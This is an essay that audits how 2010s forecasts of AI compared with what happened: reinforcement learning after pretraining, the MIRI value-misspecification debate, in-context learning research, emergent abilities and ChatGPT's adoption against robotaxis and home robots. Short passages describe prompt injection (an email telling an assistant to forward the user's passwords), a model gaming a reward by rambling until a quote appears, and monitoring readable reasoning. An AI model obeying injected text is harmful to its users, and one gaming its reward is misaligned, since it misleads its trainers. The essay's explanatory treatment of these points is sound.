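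Defenders replied that the essay describes the model's output, not its internal workings. The critic then asked what one could predict from such a description, since one could equally say that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, simulates games. One defender answered that AlphaZero cannot take the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned to play well because it was trained to win, a system trained to predict can continue in many styles.

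The defenders are right about this difference, which is what a scenario writer in 2014 would have needed to know. The word "simulator" is less important and has probably misled people about how the models work. The essay's description also fits the systems now in use much less well, because developers now train models further after training them to predict text.

### Reinforcement learning returns

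OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning in 2022 to make language models follow instructions, with rewards based on human ratings. Reinforcement learning began to return on a larger scale in September 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and described its training. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it is now standard to pretrain a model, then train it on example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning.

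The old vocabulary carries over easily. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, define the state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action as the next token. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer. Training then aims to maximise

U = E[r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where x is a prompt, y is the response, r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the constant c sets how much the reward counts against that movement. So the objective contains a penalty for straying too far from what the model already does. The Atari agent had no such penalty, because its starting behaviour was random and not worth preserving.

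The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can reward only what the system tries. An agent choosing randomly among 18 joystick positions will soon score a point, but a language model choosing randomly among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Pretraining makes sensible answers common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them.

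Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quote about 3.5 per cent of the time before training, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. Models that the team had first trained to avoid the quote did not learn it either.

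The result depended on an all-or-nothing reward. With accurate partial credit for getting closer, reinforcement learning could teach even behaviour the starting model almost never produced. Partial credit is easy to define for a film quote but much harder for most real work, so pretraining probably matters more in practice than this exception suggests.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining limits how capable a model can become. Its main evidence is that training on just 1,000 worked examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of an early version of o1, which suggests the model could already reason. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes related evidence from Yue and colleagues. Models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their starting models on the first attempt, but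 the starting models often catch up if they get enough attempts.

*KARL* (2026), which studies agents that search for and use information, provides contrary evidence. It found that reinforcement learning raised the best score at every number of attempts, and that the trained model solved problems its starting model had not. This is better evidence of new ability than a higher first-attempt score, but it is not conclusive, because a model that fails a hundred times might succeed on the thousandth attempt.

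Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every component reliably but still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for them to start learning.

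This evidence suggests that some later training can exceed what pretraining supplied. But pretraining determines where reinforcement learning can begin, and expectations in 2016 were wrong about this. OpenAI planned to develop general learning algorithms through games, robots and language tasks, and expected conversation to need something new. Instead, conversation came from training models to predict text, and reinforcement learning became powerful outside games only once it could start from a language model.

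Today's coding agents come close to other parts of what OpenAI had wanted: a single agent, one format for many environments (now text), and complex tasks given in ordinary language. They also perform longer tasks than the game agents did. Clay and colleagues put the famous successes of older reinforcement learning at 250 to 3,000 actions, and estimate that a conversation of many turns could easily involve more than 10,000.

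Bostrom's classes have also become somewhat more useful again, because developers now train models to complete tasks. A system that spends a day fixing software on request fits his genie class. A planner who dropped the older arguments about goal-seeking AI in 2022 because GPT-3 had no goals would have done so too soon.

### What the miss cost

OpenAI seems to have lost little from the shift to language models. It had kept money for unexpected ideas, and it built the GPT models. People working on AI safety had more to lose, because they were trying to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, and much of their theory concerned agents with a fixed goal.

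The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long warned that people would find it very hard to tell an AI what they wanted. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a literal-minded genie could grant the wish in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

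Language models do not behave like the broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* when someone asks them for everyday help. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should therefore revise its view. He separated the problem of writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the problem of making an AI care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the second problem was easy.

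Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values made them hard to instil, because developers would have to get all of that detail into the AI's preferences, and an AI could know the detail without acquiring those preferences. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 with phoning a random stranger to ask what is good. The stranger would often give a sound answer, but nobody thinks this solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

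Another participant pointed out that the comparison with a stranger is weaker than it looks. A stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas developers can build a language model into the system and consult it at every step. But the system might still not act on the advice, and the advice might not stay sound when a much more powerful system searches for outcomes that score well.

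Both sides can point to documents from the time. Barnett's strongest evidence is probably a MIRI-linked web page on "value identification", which describes a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return what people truly value. The page suggests that having this function would probably solve "the whole problem". On MIRI's side, Soares can cite the summary of his own paper on value learning, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Everyone in the exchange was reading these texts after GPT-4's release, so hindsight could have affected either side.

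The central argument seems to hold, although some of its best-known illustrations do not. Reinforcement learning has even brought back a mild form of the broom example. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models for any response that contained the film quote, they had to add a length penalty because a model could otherwise earn the reward by rambling until the quote appeared.

MIRI did fail to predict the order of events. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledging that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at general science. Yudkowsky also said that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and that the steps along the way are harder to predict than the end point.

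That order affects what safety researchers can do. If machines understand language years before they become dangerous, rather than only just before, researchers have time to test how models interpret instructions, or to require them to reason in text that people can read. One participant in the exchange gave readable reasoning as an example, and developers now monitor such text for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers who had expected this order could have started this work sooner, though it is hard to say how much difference that would have made. The MIRI researchers doubted that good language skills would help much with the hardest part of the problem.

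### Grades

The table separates the rise of language models from the later arrival of agents that take instructions in ordinary language.

| Development | OpenAI's technical goals (2016) | Bostrom's four classes (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: systems trained on text, and not agents trained in games, become the leading general-purpose AI | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent |
| Detailed: a model trained only to predict text can converse and take on many roles without separate training for each | Absent | Absent |
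| Later: people give AI agents complex tasks in ordinary language | Anticipated | Anticipated |

OpenAI gets the middle grade in the first row because language was one of its three projects, but the post doesn't suggest that language would lead the other two. The founders expected new paradigms for conversation, but that expectation would fit almost any method that eventually worked, and it would not have led a planner to watch what happened as language models grew. A generous coder might still raise the second grade because of it.

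Bostrom received two "absent" grades partly because he was writing about how to control a superintelligence, not how developers would train one. The grades still matter to anyone who used his classes as a list of the kinds of AI to prepare for. The idea that each class could imitate the others comes closest to describing GPT, but Bostrom used it to compare the classes' ultimate abilities and did not suggest that the first widely capable system would have no fixed role.

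## In-context learning

A user can often give a language model a new task by showing it a few solved examples. The prompt below (the text a user gives the model) sorts sentences under two invented labels.

```
The bus broke down in the rain -> bar
My sister got the job she wanted -> foo
The hotel lost our booking -> bar
We laughed the whole way home -> foo
The cake tasted of soap ->
```

When the examples in a prompt label bad experiences "bar", a capable model gives a new bad experience the same label. Nothing in its training linked "bar" to bad experiences, and the next prompt could swap the labels. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave prompts like this, with up to twelve examples, to models of three to four billion parameters, and the models tended to choose the right label.

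The model's weights do not change. If the user starts again without the examples, "foo" and "bar" have no particular meaning. The older method, fine-tuning, would train the model further on thousands of labelled sentences and produce a changed copy for this one task.

### What the GPT-3 paper tested

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made in-context learning widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens of text each. They then tested the models on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks, without changing any weights.

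In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. The one-shot condition added one solved example. In the few-shot condition, the prompt contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The table gives GPT-3's scores on two of the tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
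| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

On TriviaQA, the examples helped only a little, probably because GPT-3 either had learned a fact in training or had not. Even so, with one example it scored as well as a leading system that had been fine-tuned for such questions and could look up documents.

In the other task, the model received a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and had to return "succession". GPT-3 recovered about one word in twelve from the instruction alone, and two in three with 100 examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the model learns the task from the prompt, because text like this is probably rare in the training data.

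Larger models made better use of examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Arithmetic improved more abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit additions, while GPT-3 solved all of them and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain much of GPT-3's accuracy on them.

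But none of the models could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above an older fine-tuned model (69.0) but far below the best one (89.0). Someone reading the paper in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that in-context learning was a convenient but inferior substitute for fine-tuning.

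Brown and colleagues also left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or only recognised tasks it had seen in training. They suspected the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it could use "screeg", an invented verb for swinging a sword at something, after reading one definition.

### How it works

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can disable some heads and test which abilities get worse.

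The best-known type is the induction head. If a text runs A B C A B, an induction head at the second B copies the token that followed the first B, which makes C more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in small models these heads appear abruptly during training, just as the models become much better at using context. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a later study that supports their claim, in which disabling the strongest induction heads made models considerably worse at learning from examples.

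Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied twelve models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. When researchers add that output to a run without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. Because the two groups of heads have similar properties, they disabled each group while leaving intact the heads that ranked highly on both measures. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads.

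Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to measurement. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a different skill from picking up a task. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so the simpler mechanism may be a step towards the more capable one.

Gao and Gao traced the "foo" and "bar" case in more detail. As the model processes each label, about twenty heads in its middle layers add information about the type of sentence before it, such as pleasant or unpleasant. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's type with this stored information and copy the labels that match. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely, which counteracts a bias towards repeating it.

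In a test of the matching step, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite kind, while keeping its label, cut the odds on the original answer by a factor of about 18 on average. Replacing it with another sentence of the same kind changed the odds by only about 8 per cent. This is good causal evidence, but it covers only fairly small models sorting sentences into two classes, and it doesn't explain how models follow instructions or do long tasks.

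Other researchers ask what a model computes when it learns from a prompt, whichever heads do the work. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on sets of artificial tasks and compared them with two ideal predictors. Both use the same rule:

P(next item) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(next item | task)

The memorising predictor sums only over the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor sums over every task of that type. Suppose a model is trained on draws from two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent. It then receives 1,000 draws from a new urn, 600 of them red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80 per cent chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it a 60 per cent chance, which fits the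 new urn.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then memorised after more training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports separate circuits for the two strategies in two-layer models, and a threshold in the number of training tasks below which the models settled into memorising.

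If large language models have a similar threshold, researchers who worked with less varied data would have seen little sign of the ability. That could help explain why so few people expected it, though nobody has shown that results from urns and two-layer models hold for models trained on web data.

Models can also learn from prompts in a more literal sense. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises mathematical work on transformers that fit straight-line relationships to examples in their input. Each layer of these transformers can carry out one step of gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks. Again, the proofs concern greatly simplified models.

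### What earlier scenario sets assumed

In January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published K. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many AI systems perform tasks for clients. When a client needs a new service, other AI services develop a system to provide it. General intelligence then belongs to the whole pool of services, including those that develop new ones.

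Drexler expected developers to build services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design as substantially distinct systems. He also separated learning from performance. Each released version could be "a fixed, stable software object". Developers would collect experience from many copies, train an upgrade centrally, test it and distribute it. He thought this separation was important for control, because a system that does not have to learn while it works can be more predictable.

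Much of this was right. AI companies do train models centrally, release them with fixed weights and sell access as a service. Drexler even listed a general-purpose conversational interface among the things a pool of AI services might provide. But he did not expect a fixed system to learn new tasks while in use. GPT-3's weights stayed the same after release, yet users got it to perform tasks that nobody had developed it for.

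Drexler's defenders can answer that he told readers to focus on services rather than how developers implement them, so one model in many roles still counts as many services. This is a good defense of his argument that advanced AI need not be one agent with one goal, but a weaker defense of his safety measures, which include testing services before deployment. If a prompt can turn a translation system into something else, testing its translations covers only a small part of what it can do.

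Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used similar scenarios in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey from the same period. They questioned people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Narrow systems, each made for one task or class of tasks, could reach that share collectively, but a broadly capable system had to be a single algorithm that could do a wide variety of tasks. The table shows the median estimate of when each scenario would be as likely as not to have occurred.

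| Share of human tasks | Narrow systems | Broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues linked their survey's narrow scenarios to Drexler's model. They included no scenario in which a broadly capable system could do only half of human tasks, explaining in a footnote that they did not envision such a system being feasible, so respondents had no chance to forecast one. Yet language models developed in roughly this way, as single systems that could attempt almost any task involving text but for years did many of them badly.

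The definition of "broadly capable" also didn't distinguish systems that need separate training for each task from those that don't, a difference that later proved important. The phrase "single algorithm" could describe both DeepMind's Atari agent, which was trained separately for each of 49 games, and GPT-3, which could change tasks with no further training. The assumption that new tasks need new development was common at the time. Stanford's AI100 panel also wrote in 2016 that each application had to be built separately.

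### Partial precedents and grades

Some researchers had already built systems that learned with fixed weights. They worked in meta-learning, which involves training a system on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Brown and colleagues cite two precedents. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network on many simple mathematical functions, and it could then estimate a new one from examples in its input. In 2016, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained a network that could recognise a new class of image from a single example.

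The basic idea was nearly twenty years old when GPT-3 appeared. But the earlier researchers had designed their training to produce this ability, using families of similar tasks. They did not show that a model could learn it by predicting web text, or use it for tasks as different as translation and arithmetic.

GPT-2 came much closer. In 2019 OpenAI tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and it mostly did poorly. It correctly answered 4 per cent of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 later reached 29.9 per cent when given examples in its prompt. GPT-2 could also translate a little between English and French, even though OpenAI had filtered non-English text out of its training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

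Brown and colleagues describe the GPT-2 work as an early attempt at in-context learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's yearly review of the field, calls GPT-3's behaviour surprising and says it was mostly absent from GPT-2. Both are fair, since the method existed in 2019 but was hardly useful.

| Document | Broad: one system takes on many new tasks without separate development for each | Detailed: a released text model picks up new tasks from instructions or examples in its input, with fixed weights |
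|---|---|---|
| Drexler (2019) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) | Present in the wrong form or order | Absent |
| Meta-learning papers (2001 and 2016) | Anticipated | Present in the wrong form or order |
| GPT-2 paper (2019) | Anticipated | Anticipated |

Drexler gets the middle grade because he expected an open-ended supply of new abilities but thought they would come from new systems. The survey gets the same grade because it describes a single general system only as one that can already do nearly everything. A more generous coder might raise either grade, since both documents discuss broad AI seriously.

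Research papers anticipated in-context learning better than the forecast scenarios did, but planners were not using those papers. The GPT-2 paper also came only 15 months before GPT-3 and was arguably an early example of in-context learning rather than an anticipation of it. A government that needed five years to prepare would have had to foresee in-context learning from research on meta-learning, which would have been very difficult.

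### Why the miss mattered

When every new use of AI needs its own development project, each project has a team and a budget, and somebody can inspect it before release. In-context learning removed much of the development work, so one released model could serve thousands of uses, most of them chosen by people outside the company that built it. A criminal with a new idea no longer needed to collect a dataset or train a model.

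Brown and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they wrote that misuse is hard to anticipate because people often use models in ways their researchers never intended. OpenAI had been monitoring forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud. After GPT-2's release, it found plenty of talk about misuse there, but few experiments and no successful deployments. These findings were reassuring about misuse in 2019, but less so for GPT-3, which could do far more with a short prompt.

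Users and researchers can also discover a model's abilities after its release. In 2022, researchers reported that large language models solved more reasoning problems when the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) describes this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, and a simpler version, also from 2022, in which the user gives no examples and adds "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

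Suppose a library has 48 books, lends out 19 and gets 7 back. A model that has to answer at once must produce 36 without writing any steps. If it first writes that 48 minus 19 is 29, that number becomes part of its input, and it only has to add 7. The weights are the same in both cases, so a test that allows only immediate answers will underestimate the model. Developers later trained models to reason this way without being prompted to, as OpenAI did with o1.

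A safety test at release gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because the people who run the test may not know the best way to prompt the model. A scenario set in which abilities arrive only with new systems gives planners no reason to test an old system again.

A model may also follow instructions in text the user did not write. If someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the assistant may do so, because the user's request and the stranger's instruction both reach the model as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A conventional translation program would only translate the instruction. A planner who expected separate services with fixed tasks would have had little reason to prepare for this attack.

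### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Scenario writers might be excused for missing an ability if there was no sign of it beforehand. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the results of smaller models. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) lists in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning among their examples.

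Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
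|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

A model can improve steadily while its test score barely moves for a long time. This was true to some extent of GPT-3's arithmetic tests, because the model had to produce the exact answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument that measures such as the probability of each token follow a smooth and predictable curve.

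Later work suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in their training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, including the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. All three improved markedly only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

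*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On addition problems longer than those in the training data, the models' performance fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. A sudden jump from one model size to the next could therefore be partly due to chance if the developers trained only one model of each size.

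There may also have been fewer surprises than there seemed to be. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, a scenario writer mainly had to foresee that models would get better at using their prompts. Before testing GPT-3, Brown and colleagues already thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly as models grew, because loss had fallen smoothly with size.

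If Wei and colleagues are right, planners cannot use results from small models to rule out a new ability in the next model, so they need a catch-all scenario and tests during training. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, planners can use a well-chosen measure to foresee a new ability years ahead. The findings of Du and colleagues fall between these two views, because developers can often predict a model's loss but may not know which level of loss brings a new ability until a model has reached it.

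Even on the most optimistic view, somebody has to measure the right ability. A smooth curve for three-digit addition would help only a forecaster who had thought to test addition. In 2020 no one had a curve for chain-of-thought prompting, because researchers had not yet established the method. Better measures would therefore help more with developments that forecasters expect to arrive later than they do than with developments that nobody has listed.

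## Chatbots reach the public before robots

For two years after GPT-3 appeared, mainly programmers and researchers used in-context learning. Nearly everyone else first tried it in a chatbot, when few people had ridden in a driverless car and hardly any owned a robot other than a floor cleaner. Experts in the mid-2010s had expected these technologies to reach the public in a different order.

### What Stanford's panel expected

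*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is a good document to audit because its intended readers included governments, companies and research funders, and many later reports cited it. It is the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is hosted by Stanford University and plans to assess the field every five years for at least a century. In it, seventeen experts described how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030 in eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment, and entertainment.

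In its boldest forecast, the panel wrote that self-driving transport "will soon be commonplace" and that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work as a result. It also expected self-driving cars to be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body and to strongly influence public opinion of AI.

The words "with a physical body" allow for the possibility that people would meet AI in software first, as many already had through phone assistants. But the forecast about public opinion was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in a computing magazine, notes that anyone who mentions AI at the columnist's university almost certainly means systems that generate text or images.

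The panel was probably too confident about self-driving cars because it had just seen forecasters underestimate them. In 2004, no team finished a US government race for driverless vehicles across a stretch of desert. By 2016, Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles, and the panel remarked that few people had predicted such quick progress.

The panel was more cautious about home robots. Growth had been disappointingly slow, and the only big success was the robot vacuum cleaner. One company had sold 16 million of them. Real homes have stairs, reliable hardware is expensive, and there were few other jobs people would pay a robot to do. The panel expected these limits to confine home robots to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". That forecast has held up well, although the panel also thought research on robot arms might reach the home around 2025.

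Two general claims in the report proved less accurate. The panel wrote that each application of AI needs years of focused research and "careful, unique construction". This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but the panel assumed it would still hold in 2030. Its eight chapters therefore describe separate systems for tasks such as tutoring, diagnosis and translation, and none describes a single product that does a little of everything.

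The other claim was that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue", because the technology improves incrementally. The policy chapter qualifies this by adding that small improvements in techniques, data or computing power can occasionally lead to game-changing applications, which describes ChatGPT much better than the original claim does.

The panel did list dialogue that goes beyond replies to set phrases as a current direction in language research. It also expected people to talk with robots and entertainment systems, awkwardly at first and then more naturally. A planner could have found the idea of a talking machine in the report, but presented as a better way to control other products.

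### Which jobs looked safe

Studies of automation gave planners another expected order. The best known was *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how likely each of 702 US occupations was to be automated. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine features of those jobs, such as the dexterity, originality or persuasion each required, and used it to rate all 702.

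The features represented three kinds of task that Frey and Osborne expected to remain hard for computers: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creative work, and work that requires social skills. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% |
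| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Graphic designers | 8% |
| Developers of software applications | 4% |
| Writers and authors | 4% |

Generative AI reached the occupations at the bottom of the table first. However, Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible over perhaps a decade or two, and did not forecast when anyone would sell it. Their model also rated some language work as easy to automate, including telemarketing (99 per cent) and technical writing (89 per cent).

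But they did expect an order, with a first wave of automation in transport, production and office support, then a plateau while engineers worked on creative and social intelligence. The numbers also depended on expert opinion more than they appear to, since the model was trained on 70 human judgements and extended them to the other occupations. If the experts in 2013 were wrong about creative work, the model could not correct the error.

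The consultancy McKinsey, unusually, has published a revision of its own forecast dates. In 2017, it estimated that technology might match a typical person at understanding natural language by 2027 at the earliest. In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), it changed that year to 2023. It also moved the midpoint of its range for automating half of all working time about a decade earlier, to 2045. Most of the change came from work that requires expertise, judgement or communication, while the estimates for physical work barely changed.

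McKinsey's revision therefore did more than bring dates forward. A planner who had moved every date in the 2017 estimates earlier by the same number of years would still have expected too much of robots relative to office software.

### A "research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. According to Charlie Warzel and Karen Hao's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

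The staff had reasons to expect less demand. Developers had been able to pay for similar models since early that year, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, later said that ChatGPT was hardly different from them in raw ability on standard tests. But it was easier to talk to, free, and available in a web browser. The people who knew most about the technology underestimated demand by at least a factor of ten, even though they were forecasting only a week ahead.

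Outside observers also guessed low. Nine days after the release, Fortune (2022) quoted the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, who thought that chatbots would not replace Google's search engine but that taking even 5 per cent of its market would be huge. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager, reports that by November 2026 ChatGPT was handling about 20 per cent as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI defined "search-like" itself, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

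| Date | Users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million in total |
| January 2023 | About 100 million a month, as estimated by the bank UBS |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million a week |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million a week |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion a week |

The last two figures come from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg for the latest count and adds that more than 100 million people now pay. The true number of people is probably lower, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to OpenAI's own study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Even half the reported number would be 600 million. Google's rival app, Gemini, has also reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

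News reports often compare this growth with Facebook's. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says Facebook took six years to reach a billion, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The longer time is right, because Facebook opened in February 2004 and passed a billion monthly users in the autumn of 2012. But some of the difference between Facebook and ChatGPT has nothing to do with AI, because Facebook, unlike ChatGPT, had to grow while many people were still getting their first smartphone.

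OpenAI later made the opposite mistake, overestimating ChatGPT's growth. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that the company aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late. When it set that target, it was extrapolating the growth of an existing product, which is much easier than guessing how many people will want a new one.

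People also use the chatbot for many purposes. Tech Digest describes a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard that covered 1.5 million conversations. Seeking information, getting practical guidance and writing together made up 77 per cent of use. In the 2016 Stanford report's terms, a single product had entered education, healthcare, the workplace and entertainment at once.

### Where the robots are

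Robotaxis have got furthest. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. The public can use the service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten areas with the largest fleets, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

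California publishes better data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. ChatGPT had more than 3,000 weekly users worldwide for each of those weekly rides.

The service still has trouble with costs and reliability. From July to September, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, and the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter. The division includes other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

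The Stanford panel was right that driverless cars would work, but wrong to say "soon." Ten years later, a resident of San Francisco may see robotaxis every day, but most North Americans have never ridden in one. The panel's picture of the city was for 2030, so it could still come true.

Household robots are much further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for simple chores such as cleaning floors. Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are still rare. The research company Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories, factory trials and stage shows.

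In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. 1X planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Buyers would be paying partly for a person's work, so early sales of such robots are a poor measure of what they can do alone.

### Does Moravec's paradox predict this order?

People often explain the gap with an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people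 do it slowly and badly, so it is easier for a machine to match them.

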